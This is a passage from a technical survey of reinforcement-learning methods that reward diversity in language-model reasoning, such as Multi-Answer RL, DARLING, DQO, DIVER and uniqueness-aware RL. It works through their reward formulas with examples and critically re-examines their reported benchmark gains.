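Each chain in this data was prompted by a different phrase, but four phrases may well produce four algebraic solutions. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) proposes measuring how much solutions to the same problem differ in their reasoning, then training on dissimilar ones. It starts from 53,125 maths problems with 16 long solutions each. A language model condenses each solution into a list of step summaries, and the method compares the summaries' embeddings. The resulting divergence score is low when the core logic of the shorter solution also appears in the longer one. A terse algebraic solution should score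 low against a version that writes out every line of the same algebra, and high against a geometric solution.

Even with better examples, training by imitation never evaluates the model's own answers. Training with a reward does, and it can score a set of answers together. It can therefore reward a second answer for being both correct and different from the first, even if no example response contained those two answers together.

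### Rewarding a set of answers

Puri and colleagues built this idea into what they call Multi-Answer RL. Their prompt tells the policy to consider several possibilities in one chain of thought and then list exactly K distinct answers. If Y* is the set of valid answers and a₁ to a_K are the listed ones, the correctness reward is

R = 1[a₁ ∈ Y*] + 1[a₂ ∈ Y*] + … + 1[a_K ∈ Y*],

where each term is 1 if that answer is valid and 0 otherwise. A uniqueness rule sets the entire reward to zero if any two answers are the same after minor differences in format are removed. Without the rule, a policy could list pneumonia three times and collect three points.

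In one example, a 61-year-old man has a fever and chest pain and is coughing up blood. The dataset has nine accepted diagnoses for the case. The trained model listed pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and tuberculosis. The last two are among the nine, so the correctness reward is 2.

Two familiar objectives are special cases of this formula. With one valid answer and one listed answer, it is the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. With one valid answer and K listed answers, the reward is 1 if any of them is right, so its average is the list's pass@K. When there are several valid answers, the highest reward goes to a list containing only valid answers if K is no larger than their number, and to a list that includes all of them if K is at least as large as their number.

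This changes what the policy learns. Suppose a patient's symptoms leave a 60% chance of appendicitis, a 30% chance of a kidney stone and a 10% chance of something else, and only one diagnosis is true. A policy that gives one answer gets its highest average reward, 0.6, by always naming appendicitis. If it lists two answers, it gets its highest average reward, 0.9, by naming both appendicitis and a kidney stone. The order of the answers doesn't affect their total reward, so the correctness reward doesn't train the policy to put its best answer first.

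Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to list three answers on each of three datasets. DDXPlus contains the medical cases. HotPotQA-Modified contains trivia questions with one right answer each. The researchers removed some or all of the passages needed to find that answer. MBPP contains short programming tasks. They compared the trained model with one that had ordinary single-answer training, which they either sampled three times or prompted to list three answers. Top-1 accuracy is the accuracy of the first answer in a list, or of one randomly chosen sample.

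| Dataset | Training and use | Coverage | Tokens for three answers | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Single-answer, three samples | 0.62 | 1,191 | 0.50 |
| Diagnosis | Single-answer, prompted for a list | 0.67 | 695 | 0.42 |
| Diagnosis | Multi-answer | 0.79 | 677 | 0.42 |
| Trivia | Single-answer, three samples | 0.17 | 1,466 | 0.19 |
| Trivia | Single-answer, prompted for a list | 0.23 | 551 | 0.17 |
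| Trivia | Multi-answer | 0.27 | 544 | 0.19 |
| Coding | Single-answer, three samples | 0.98 | 512 | 0.29 |
| Coding | Single-answer, prompted for a list | 0.95 | 695 | 0.35 |
| Coding | Multi-answer | 1.35 | 235 | 0.49 |

Coverage is formally defined as the share of the three answers that are correct, but the coding values in the coverage column go above 1, so they must be counts of correct programs. On diagnosis, the coverage of three independent samples should equal the accuracy of one of them chosen at random, yet the reported figures are 0.62 and 0.50. It is therefore safer to compare models on one dataset and one measure than across datasets or measures.

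On diagnosis, multi-answer training raised coverage from 0.62 to 0.79 but lowered top-1 accuracy from 0.50 to 0.42. The loss seems to come from the list format, because asking the single-answer model for a list (middle row) also lowered its top-1 accuracy to 0.42, without new training. Multi-answer training then improved coverage without lowering top-1 accuracy further. The case of the man coughing up blood shows how the two measures can differ. The response fails on top-1 accuracy because its first answer, pulmonary embolism, is not on the accepted list, although its other two diagnoses are.

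On trivia, coverage rose and top-1 accuracy stayed at 0.19. The largest improvement was in coding, where top-1 accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.49 and the responses used less than half as many tokens. The comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because the single-answer baseline was weak. Before any reward training, Qwen3-8B scored 0.34 when prompted to list three programs, higher than the 0.29 it reached after single-answer training.

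Listing several answers in one response saves tokens because the model writes their shared reasoning only once. Puri and colleagues found that separate samples repeated much of the same reasoning even when they ended in different answers. The disadvantage is that the model has to write the listed answers one after another, while separate samples can run in parallel.

Multi-answer training also produced more variety when both models gave the same number of answers. In 30 answers per patient, the multi-answer model named about eight different diagnoses on average, and the single-answer model named about four. Longer lists contained more correct diagnoses, but a smaller share of their diagnoses was correct. In a separate comparison, the share of correct answers was 0.78 in lists of two and 0.62 in lists of five, or about 1.6 and 3.1 correct answers per list.

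Calling solutions "different" is a weaker claim for code, where programs can count as distinct even when they use the same method. One task is to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. The trained model wrote three programs that all counted as distinct, but two of them convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, while the other repeatedly divides by ten.

A second version of the training, which also rewards accurate confidence, gave similar coverage. Neither version suits a problem like the distance example, where the uniqueness rule would force the model to include two wrong answers in every list of three. Encouraging both an algebraic and a geometric route to the same answer requires a reward that depends on the reasoning.

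### Rewarding variety in the reasoning

Other researchers have added a diversity reward for the text before the final answer. They disagree about what should vary, and their formulas reward quite different behaviour.

In *Hint-Guided Diversified Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reward variety in plans. Their model first outlines up to five possible solutions in a few sentences each, then selects one and works through only that one. On one problem about the coefficients of a quadratic, a model trained with ordinary GRPO tested a few points and settled on 11. The model trained with outlines listed five plans, chose one that used Chebyshev polynomials (a family with known extreme values), and reached the correct answer, 17. On another problem, none of its outlines contained the key idea of using complex numbers, and it failed.

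Before any reward training, the policy imitates about 83,000 responses in this format from a much larger model. Training then uses GRPO with the reward

R = format + correct + 1[correct] × diversity + (group accuracy) × reliability.

The format reward is 0.1 and a correct answer earns 1. The diversity reward counts only if the final answer is right. It equals 0.5 × d × s, where d is 1 minus the average similarity between the outlines' embeddings, and s is a schedule that stays at 0 for the first 20 steps and rises to 1 by step 200. For example, if the average similarity is 0.6, d is 0.4. At step 110, s is 0.71, so the diversity reward is 0.14. At the end of training, the same outlines would earn 0.20.

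The reliability reward is 1/k when the selected outline ranks k-th in the model's confidence, measured by its token probabilities. In a group where every rollout is correct, this term can easily outweigh diversity. Selecting the second-ranked outline instead of the first lowers the reliability reward by 0.5, while the whole diversity reward stays below 0.5 as long as the similarities are positive. A response with only one outline gets the full reliability reward, because that outline ranks first, and also gets the average diversity score of the group's correct responses that list several outlines. The formula therefore doesn't penalise a policy for proposing a single outline.

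Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead reward changes of direction within one long chain of thought. By "thinking schemata" they mean two things that an annotator can mark in the text. One is a transition, such as "wait" or "alternatively", and the other is an answer candidate, a value that the model proposes as a possible final answer. They had noticed that models whose chains contained more of both tended to be more accurate, which is a correlation and could have other causes. They taught the policy to mark its own transitions and candidates by imitating 840 annotated examples, and then trained it with

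R = 2 × correct + format + diversity,

diversity = 0.1 × C + 0.1 × T + 0.2 × U + 0.3 × V.

Here C is the number of answer candidates, T the number of transitions, U the number of distinct candidates and V the number of correct ones. T is capped at 20 and the others at 15.

For the distance problem, a response that goes straight to 5 has one candidate, which is distinct and correct, and no transitions, so its diversity reward is 0.6. Another response first proposes 6, then changes the answer to 5 and checks it by another method. It has three candidates, two transitions, two distinct values and two correct candidates, so its diversity reward is 1.5. Both responses end with the right answer, but the one that began with a mistake scores higher. The diversity reward also doesn't depend on whether the final answer is right. Each new wrong candidate adds 0.3 until the limits apply, so seven of them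 add more than the 2 points given for a correct answer.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, work on questions whose answers depend on who is asked, such as items from international opinion surveys. Their method, MultiRole-R1, has the model invent people with conflicting views and reason as each of them. For each role they sample several chains and keep the most common answer. They then join the chains of three roles into one response, and the model imitates 2,700 such responses. In the reward stage,

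R = δ × correct + (1 − δ) × diversity.

For survey questions, the correctness score compares each role's answer with the known answer for that group. For questions with a single right answer, the roles vote on the answer. The diversity score averages eight text statistics, including vocabulary range, variation in sentence length and the share of word sequences that don't repeat. These statistics measure surface diversity. The variety of viewpoints comes mainly from the imitation stage.

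Wang and colleagues cite a theorem about reward shaping to argue that adding this reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The theorem applies if the added reward at each step equals the change in some function of the text so far, and that function is zero at the end. A reward of that form adds up to the same total for every response to a prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, so such a reward would cancel out. Their diversity score varies between finished responses, so it can influence training, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

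### How much the diversity reward contributes

All three designs had large reported improvements over their main baselines, but in each case much of the improvement came from sources other than the diversity reward. The table shows each design's average results with and without that reward, using only the tests for which both figures exist.

| Design and model | Measure | Without diversity reward | With it |
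|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | pass@3, four tests | 61.0 | 64.9 |
| Liang and colleagues, 7B | pass@1, five tests | 73.8 | 78.3 |
| Liang and colleagues, 32B | pass@1, five tests | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | pass@1, six tests | 72.8 | 72.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | pass@1, six tests | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | pass@1, six tests | 80.0 | 81.6 |
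| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | pass@1, six tests | 79.7 | 80.9 |

Across nine benchmarks, the outline method beat ordinary GRPO by 7.3 to 8.3 points on three models. The GRPO baseline wasn't trained to imitate the larger model's 83,000 responses, so this gap combines the effects of the rewards and the better examples. On the four tests in the table, ordinary GRPO scored 57.0, so the diversity reward accounts for about half of the total gain. Applying the diversity reward at full weight from the start, without the gradual schedule, gave 63.5. All these figures are pass@3, so they don't show whether a single response became more reliable.

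In its main result, the thinking-schemata method raised the 7B model's average on five maths tests from 54.4% to 80.4%. Imitating the annotated examples brought the average to 65.6%, and GRPO without a diversity reward brought it to 73.8%. The 80.4% also includes a change in how the model is run. If a chain of reasoning reaches the length limit without an answer, the software deletes its earliest part, or cuts it off where it began to repeat itself, and lets the model continue. The table leaves this step out, and the diversity reward then adds 4.5 points instead of 6.6. Without the step, the versions with and without the diversity reward each solve 20 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems.

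The size of the 32B gain depends on the baseline. Learning to mark transitions and candidates made this stronger model slightly worse, and GRPO without the diversity reward lowered its score further, to 82.3%. When Liang and colleagues trained the model on the same kind of examples without the marks and then applied GRPO, it reached 85.9%. The full method beats that score by 2.3 points, or by 1.5 without the change in how the model is run.

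Gains over a starting model are even less certain, because that model's score depends on how researchers run it. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 36.7% on AIME 2024 in Liang and colleagues' tests but 55.5% in Wang and colleagues' tests.

Liang and colleagues also had people read the chains to see whether the trained model was better at recovering from mistakes. On 50 problems from MATH-500, the starting model reached the right answer in 21% of cases where its first candidate was wrong, and the trained model did so in 88%. On AIME 2024 the figures were 6% and 27%. These large differences reflect the whole method, not the diversity reward alone. The same data imply that the trained model began with a wrong candidate more often on the easier MATH-500 problems (48%, against 28% for the starting model). A reward that gives extra credit for a wrong candidate followed by a right one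 could produce that pattern, although on AIME 2024 the trained model started wrong less often (about 37% against 59%).

MultiRole-R1 improved accuracy by 14.1 points on the three kinds of question it was trained on, and by 7.6 points on other tasks, compared with prompting the model to reason step by step. Most of the gain came from imitating the multi-role responses and from ordinary GRPO. The diversity reward added 1.2 to 1.6 points on three models. It made no real difference overall on the smallest model, where it raised accuracy on four tests and lowered it by more than two points on each of the other two. On AIME 2024, which doesn't involve roles, the diversity reward added 0.5 points on three models and 1.4 on the other.

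The diversity reward had a clearer effect on the number of viewpoints. Wang and colleagues counted how many different multiple-choice options each response argued for. On the opinion-survey questions, the average was 1.91 after imitation, fell to 1.73 after ordinary GRPO, and was 2.07 when GRPO included the diversity reward. The other two datasets showed the same pattern with much smaller changes. The diversity reward is computed only from surface statistics of the text, but it may reward extra viewpoints indirectly if responses that argue for more positions also tend to use a wider vocabulary.

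## The proposal to reward samples for differing from one another

Training can instead keep one solution per response and compare the responses with one another. GRPO already samples several responses per problem, so a training step can give a higher reward to one that differs from the rest of its group, such as a geometric solution when the other three are algebraic. The response format stays the same, and someone who samples several responses should find more approaches.

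In theory, such a bonus favours a rare strategy less as that strategy becomes more common. Suppose each correct solution earns 1 plus half the share of the other correct solutions that use a different strategy. When algebra is three times as common as geometry, a geometric solution earns a bonus of 0.375 and an algebraic one 0.125. This gap pushes the policy towards geometry and closes as geometry becomes more common. With β = 0.2 and the same reference model as before, training settles with algebra about 1.6 times as common as geometry, compared with three times under a plain right-or-wrong reward. Without a KL penalty, it settles at an even split, whereas under the plain reward the policy drifted towards algebra in the logit calculation.

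The proposal works only if the training software can distinguish an algebraic solution from a geometric one. The methods below differ mainly in how the software tries to do this.

### Rewarding improbable proofs

The precursor of these methods used the policy's own probabilities, so it needed no measure of difference. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It found that GRPO usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but almost never raised the probability of the least likely correct proofs.

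Those rare proofs matter a lot for search. If a model's chance of proving a theorem in one attempt doubles from 1 in 512 to 2 in 512, pass@1 rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 87%.

The "unlikeliness reward" ranks the G rollouts in a group from most to least probable, starting at rank 0. A correct proof then earns

R = 1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G,

and a wrong one earns 0. In a group of 32, the most probable proof earns 0.75 if it is correct, and the least probable earns 0.99. He and colleagues skip groups that are all correct or all wrong, so the ranking never drives an update by itself.

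Training consisted of one pass through 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. The untrained model proved 7,707 of them and ordinary GRPO proved 7,860. The best version with the unlikeliness reward proved 8,065, but it also had a stronger KL penalty and took two optimisation passes over each batch of rollouts. With those two changes and no unlikeliness reward, the total was 8,008, so the reward itself added 57 theorems. On held-out theorems, the new recipe did better with many attempts and slightly worse with one or two.

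A solution can be improbable without taking a different approach. A clumsily worded algebraic solution can be less probable than a clean geometric one, and the reward would then favour the algebraic one.

### Sorting responses by meaning

In DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), Li and colleagues replaced probability with trained classifiers that predict whether two responses are equivalent. They trained the classifier for open-ended prompts on 1,000 human-labelled pairs, and its predictions matched human labels on 78% of another 100 pairs. They trained the maths classifier on a language model's labels, and its predictions matched such labels on 89% of 200 held-out pairs.

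For the maths labels, the labelling model was also instructed to count two solutions as different if they shared a general approach but differed in crucial intermediate steps. Two algebraic solutions to the distance problem could therefore count as different if one completed the square and the other used calculus to find the minimum.

Responses that the classifier predicts to be equivalent form a cluster. A response's diversity score is the share of the other responses that fall outside its cluster. If three solutions are algebraic and one is geometric, each algebraic solution differs from one of the other three and scores 1/3, while the geometric solution differs from all three and scores 1.

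DARLING multiplies this score by the quality reward. For maths, quality is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer gets no reward however unusual it is. Suppose two of four rollouts solve the distance problem by algebra, one solves it by geometry, and one guesses wrongly. The rewards are 2/3, 2/3, 1 and 0. DARLING subtracts the mean, 0.58, without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.08 for each algebraic solution, +0.42 for geometry and −0.58 for the guess.

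The guess still raises the algebraic solutions' diversity from 1/2 to 2/3, because it lies outside their cluster. Multiplying by the diversity score also causes a problem when every rollout falls into one cluster. All the diversity scores are then 0, so as the formula stands, right and wrong answers earn the same reward.

For the open-ended tests, Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts and used a reward model to score quality. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval is a test in which a language model compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The last column gives the average number of distinct responses per prompt on NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

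| Training | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.9 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 2.08 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6 | 2.28 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 45.6 | 3.53 |
| Quality × new four-word sequences | 53.8 | 3.59 |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 5.49 |

Ordinary GRPO cut the number of distinct responses by more than half, while DARLING kept it slightly above the starting level and scored highest on quality. More than half of the quality gain over GRPO came from no longer dividing by the standard deviation, a change that had almost no effect on variety by itself. The 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with 2.31 distinct responses after GRPO and 4.26 after DARLING. When asked four times for one shop to try for a leather wallet, that model originally answered Amazon every time. After DARLING, it suggested Bellroy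 twice, Fossil once and Coach once.

The variety column probably overstates DARLING's benefit. NoveltyBench counts distinct responses with its own classifier, but that classifier and the one in DARLING's reward were both trained on human judgements from the same collection. The test therefore measures something very close to what the training maximised.

The maths results don't have this problem, because they depend only on whether answers are right. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 14 billion parameters on 10,000 problems and tested them on four competition sets. The smaller model averaged 23.4% at pass@1 after GRPO and 26.9% after DARLING, and 53.4% and 61.0% at pass@128. For the larger model, the test-by-test scores average 32.2% after GRPO and 36.1% after DARLING at pass@1, and 60.0% and 70.2% at pass@128. Its pass@1 gain is therefore 3.9 points, although the paper's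 summary lists it as 1.9.

The largest gain was on HMMT, the hardest set, where the larger model's pass@128 rose from 34% to 50%. HMMT has 30 problems, so the gain is about five problems. Two of the other three sets are equally small.

The choice of diversity measure mattered more in maths than in chat. When the researchers replaced the classifier with a reward for four-word sequences that no other rollout contained, the smaller model's pass@1 fell to 22.5%, below that of ordinary GRPO, because the policy learned to produce new word sequences without new mathematics. Multiplying the quality and diversity scores mattered less. In the chat tests, adding them on a common scale instead gave a win rate of 53.2% and 5.23 distinct responses, close to DARLING's results.

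### Measuring the space that responses span

A classifier answers only yes or no, so it treats a slightly different solution and a completely different one alike. Chen and colleagues use a continuous measure in their method, DQO (Diversity Quality Optimization). A small pretrained network turns each response into a vector, called an embedding, which they scale to length 1. The similarity of two responses, s, is the dot product of their vectors, which is 1 for identical vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones.

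For two responses, the similarity table L has 1 on the diagonal and their similarity s in the other two cells. Its determinant, 1 − s², is the squared area of the parallelogram their vectors span. That area is 0 when the responses are identical and 1 when their vectors are perpendicular. With more responses, the determinant is the squared volume of the solid their vectors span.

Chen and colleagues prefer volume to average distance because a few widely separated clusters can give a policy a large average distance. They showed this by asking trained models 100 times to recommend a city to visit. The model trained with GRPO named Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. The model rewarded for average distance named four cities, with New Orleans and Asheville making up 85 of the answers. The model rewarded for the determinant named eleven cities, and the most common, Budapest, appeared 45 times.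 The objection applies less to DARLING, which treats all clusters as equally far apart, so spreading rollouts over more clusters always raises the average score.

DQO adds α × log det(L) to the total quality reward of the group, where α is the weight on diversity. If α equals the KL penalty's weight β, the ideal distribution over pairs of responses multiplies the probability each pair would have without this term by 1 − s², where s is the similarity between the two responses. A pair with similarity 0.2 gets a factor of 0.96, and a pair with similarity 0.95 gets about 0.10. If two such pairs were otherwise equally likely and equally good, the ideal distribution would produce the dissimilar one about ten times as often. A real policy can't fully achieve this because it draws its responses independently, so it can't make the second response use geometry whenever the first used algebra.

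The formula also breaks down when two responses are identical, because the determinant is then 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. Chen and colleagues fix this by adding the identity matrix I, which adds 1 to each diagonal cell. For two responses, the determinant becomes 4 − s². The change makes training stable but greatly weakens the preference for variety. Under the same assumptions, the ideal policy would produce the dissimilar pair only about 1.3 times as often as the similar one.

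The last step gives each response its own share of the credit. The bonus for response i is

α × log[det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I)],

where L₋ᵢ is the similarity table without that response. With two responses, leaving one out gives a determinant of 2, so at α = 1 each response earns log((4 − s²)/2). This is about 0.44 at a similarity of 0.95 and 0.68 at 0.2. Two identical responses still earn 0.41 each.

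In a group of two, both responses always earn the same bonus, so singling one out takes at least three responses. Suppose two algebraic solutions have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.2 to a geometric one. The geometric solution earns 0.68 and each algebraic solution earns 0.43. In a group of four, the usual size in these experiments, the bonus ranges from 0.22 when all the responses are identical to 0.69 for a response perpendicular to the others.

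DQO adds the diversity bonus to every response, right or wrong. Chen and colleagues also used a reward model to score quality in maths, because the policy learned to pad correct answers with irrelevant text when they used an answer check.

On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DQO had a pass@1 of 76.3%, against 76.8% for GRPO. DQO did better when the model had ten attempts, with a pass@10 of 91.2% against 87.9%. A simpler bonus, which rewards unpredictability in individual tokens, beat DQO on both measures, with 77.0% and 92.6%, although its responses shared more of their wording. DQO's embeddings therefore gave it no advantage in accuracy over the simpler bonus on this test.

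A higher diversity weight didn't hurt accuracy on GSM8K. At α = 5, pass@1 was 77.7% and pass@10 was 93.3%. The trade-off is clearer on Dolly, a collection of general instructions on which Chen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model. The quality scores in this table come from a reward model, and the baseline is PPO without a diversity bonus.

| Diversity weight α | Share of four-word sequences that are distinct | Quality of one response | Best quality among ten |
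|---|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5.84 | 8.79 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 5.47 | 8.56 |
| 2.0 | 0.82 | 5.42 | 8.69 |

Variety and quality both improved up to a weight of 1. Above that, a single response was worse than the baseline's, but the best of ten was still better. Someone who can pick the best of several responses would therefore accept a higher weight than someone who reads only one. When the researchers scaled the added identity matrix down to a tenth at α = 1, almost all the word sequences were distinct, but the quality of a single response fell by nearly half.

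### Counting new wording and new equations

The measures that take the least compute need no extra model. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called DIVER with two such measures. Textual diversity is 1 minus a response's average BLEU score against the others in its group. BLEU is a score from machine translation that counts shared word sequences. Equational diversity is the share of a response's formulas that appear in no other response. A solution with ten formulas, seven of them unique, scores 0.7.

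Comparing solutions by their equations reveals more about the mathematics than comparing their wording, but it can still mislead. One algebraic solution to the distance problem substitutes y = (25 − 3x)/4 and another substitutes x = (25 − 4y)/3. Both use the same strategy, but they score highly for being different because they share almost no formulas after the first line.

Before designing the reward, Hu, Zhang and colleagues checked whether variety among rollouts helps training. They used these two measures to split GRPO rollouts into more and less varied subsets, then trained a separate model on each. The model trained on the more varied subset scored 1.8 points higher on maths tests and 2.6 higher on other tests. This supports the idea that varied rollouts are better for training, even if the measures capture strategy only loosely.

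DIVER turns the diversity score into a reward through potential-based shaping. The bonus at each token is the change in the score, γ × d(text after the token) − d(text before it), where d is the diversity score and γ is a discount factor. When the software adds up these changes over a whole response, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the finished response's diversity score times a power of γ, so it doesn't have to score partial text.

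Hu, Zhang and colleagues present a theorem that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The theorem doesn't apply here, for the same reason it doesn't apply to the MultiRole-R1 reward: the score isn't zero at the end of a response. The theorem also assumes a fixed weight on the bonus, but DIVER lowers the weight during training.

DIVER protects correctness more directly by giving the bonus only to correct answers and capping its size, so a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 and a correct one gets at least 1. When the researchers gave the bonus to all responses, the model wrote longer and longer text and its test scores fell sharply.

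The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The baseline was a GRPO variant that already encourages exploration by loosening the limit on probability increases. It averaged 40.7% on six maths tests, while DIVER averaged 42.3% with textual diversity, 43.0% with equational diversity and 43.1% with both. On three tests outside maths, the baseline averaged 55.2% and the combined version 58.8%. Equational diversity did better than textual diversity in maths and worse elsewhere (56.5% against 58.4%), but the gaps are too small to settle which is more useful.

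DIVER's lead was larger with more attempts. Its pass@32 on AIME 2025 was 50.0%, 6.7 points above the next-best method that Hu, Zhang and colleagues highlight. With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, it solved 86.7%, also 6.7 points ahead of the runner-up. Each lead amounts to two problems out of 30. In these tests, all the reward-trained models also stayed ahead of the base model at 1,024 attempts, unlike those that Yue and colleagues tested.

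None of this establishes that DIVER's solutions use more strategies, and other researchers have since tested both DIVER and DQO on that question.

### Weighting solutions by the rarity of their strategy

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) target differences in strategy directly in *Rewarding the Rare*. Their method, uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning, uses a language model judge to group all the rollouts for a problem by approach. In their example, x² − 5x + 6 = 0, two solutions that apply the quadratic formula belong in the same group even if one skips some steps, while a solution that factors the expression into (x − 2)(x − 3) belongs in another. They instruct the judge to separate solutions only when their overall strategies are completely distinct, which is a much coarser standard than DARLING's.

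The judge comes from the same family as the policy but is larger. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, for example, they used a 72-billion-parameter judge. If a rollout belongs to a group of f rollouts, its new advantage is

(GRPO advantage) / f^α,

where α is between 0 and 1 and sets the strength of the effect.

The earlier group had two correct algebraic solutions, one correct geometric solution and one wrong guess. Ordinary GRPO gives each correct solution an advantage of +0.58 and the guess −1.73. With α = 1, each algebraic solution gets +0.29 and the geometric one keeps +0.58. The algebraic solutions' total advantage now equals the geometric solution's instead of being twice as large. This counters the drift in the logit calculation.

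The method rescales an existing advantage, so it can't make a correct solution's advantage negative, whereas an added bonus can. It also has no effect when every rollout is correct, because all the advantages are then zero and rescaling leaves them at zero.

The formula also divides the penalties for failures, which can hurt rare strategies. Suppose a policy makes three algebraic attempts, two right and one wrong, and one geometric attempt that fails. GRPO gives both failures −1. With α = 1, the failed algebraic attempt gets −0.33 and the failed geometric attempt still gets −1. A rare strategy therefore gains more from a success than a common one does, but also loses more from a failure. If a hard strategy usually fails, the method could discourage the attempts it is meant to protect.

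Hu, Wang and colleagues trained separate models for maths, physics and medicine. They summarise each pass@k curve by AUC@K, roughly the average of pass@k for k from 1 to K. These are the AUC@256 scores for Qwen2.5-7B. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, here limited to maths.

| Test | Starting model | After GRPO | After uniqueness-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
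| HLE, maths | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| Physics competition problems | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.347 |
| Medical cases | 0.682 | 0.686 | 0.690 |

Ordinary GRPO lowered the average on three of the four tests, as one would expect if it narrows the range of problems the model can solve. Uniqueness-aware training beat the starting model on every test except HLE, where it matched it. With a second model, Qwen3-8B, it also beat two other methods for encouraging exploration, though by small margins. On HLE, its AUC@64 was 0.217, compared with 0.205 for the better of the two.

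The researchers then checked directly which strategies the models used. For each of 20 AIME problems, they collected several human solutions and merged those that used the same idea. They drew 32 responses per problem and checked by hand which of the human methods appeared among the correct responses. The trained model covered more methods than the starting model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, coverage rose from two of five methods to all five. On a counting problem, it rose from one of four methods to three.

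This is more direct evidence about strategy than any pass@k score, but it is weak, because all four changes would favour the trained model one time in sixteen even if training had made no difference. The comparison was also with the starting model, not with one trained by ordinary GRPO, so it doesn't separate the effect of the rarity weights from that of reward training in general.

### How the designs differ

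| Method | What it compares | What measures the difference | Can a wrong answer earn the bonus? | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, unlikeliness reward | Probability under the policy | The policy's own probabilities | No | Almost none |
| Li and colleagues, DARLING | Meaning, or solution steps in maths | A trained classifier | No in maths; in chat, low quality shrinks it | Classifying pairs of rollouts (28 pairs for eight) |
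| Chen and colleagues, DQO | Embeddings of whole responses | A small pretrained network | Yes | Negligible (36.2 seconds per step on maths, against 36.8 for GRPO) |
| Hu, Zhang and colleagues, DIVER | Word sequences or formulas | A fixed text-matching rule | No | Text matching only |
| Hu, Wang and colleagues, uniqueness-aware | High-level strategy | A larger language model | No | A judge four to ten times the policy's size reads every rollout |

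The researchers used different models, training data and tests, so the methods can't be ranked by the size of their gains. In the table, the measures that come closest to capturing strategy also take the most resources to run. The less demanding measures respond to any change in the text, even when the strategy stays the same.

The methods also behave differently once a policy gets most problems right. When every rollout in a group is correct, DARLING, DQO and DIVER still distinguish between them. In maths training with DARLING or DIVER, the diversity score then determines the whole update, so any error in it directly affects training. In DQO, the reward model's quality scores still count too. The unlikeliness reward and uniqueness-aware training have no effect on all-correct groups. That makes them safer, but it also means they don't influence the easy problems that, in Yuan and colleagues'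 analysis, caused most of the loss of variety.

Two papers from September 2026 address some of these weaknesses. In *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues train models to write programs for optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest delivery route. The model labels each program with one of three strategies: calling a general-purpose solver, writing an exact algorithm, or searching for a good approximate answer. Fixed rules check the label against the code, so no language model is needed to judge strategy. Only programs that find the right value can earn the bonus. If seven of eight successful programs call a solver and one uses approximate search, the strategy score is 1 for the search program and 0.06 for each of the others.

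Zhang and colleagues also tested the bonus's effect while holding the data and GRPO settings fixed. Across four benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.6% at pass@1 and 58.5% at pass@8 without any diversity reward. The strategy bonus raised these to 44.0% and 61.5%. A further bonus for programs with unusual running times brought them to 45.6% and 62.3%. The approach depends on knowing the possible strategies in advance, which is realistic for route planning but much harder for competition maths.

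*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) addresses the problem that independent samples can't coordinate. Its method, MoDA, adds a role number to the prompt, as in "You are role 3", and trains the model to answer the same question differently in each of six roles. The model could then learn to use algebra in one role and geometry in another. A response earns a diversity bonus only if its quality passes a threshold based on the starting model's answers to that prompt. The bonus is the distance to the most similar response in the group, so two near-copies both earn almost no bonus, however much they differ from the rest.

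When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B gave 18 different answers before this training and 40 after it. Without the role number in the prompt, the model goes back to giving a single ordinary answer, so a user can include the number only when variety is useful.

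## The proposal to keep variety by changing the training objective or data

A bonus for difference can only reward solutions that the policy samples. If training has made geometric solutions so rare that a group of eight rollouts almost never includes one, the solutions are usually all algebraic and the bonus has nothing to reward. Some researchers therefore try to stop variety from disappearing by changing what training maximises, how it penalises drift from the reference model, or which solutions the policy continues to train on.

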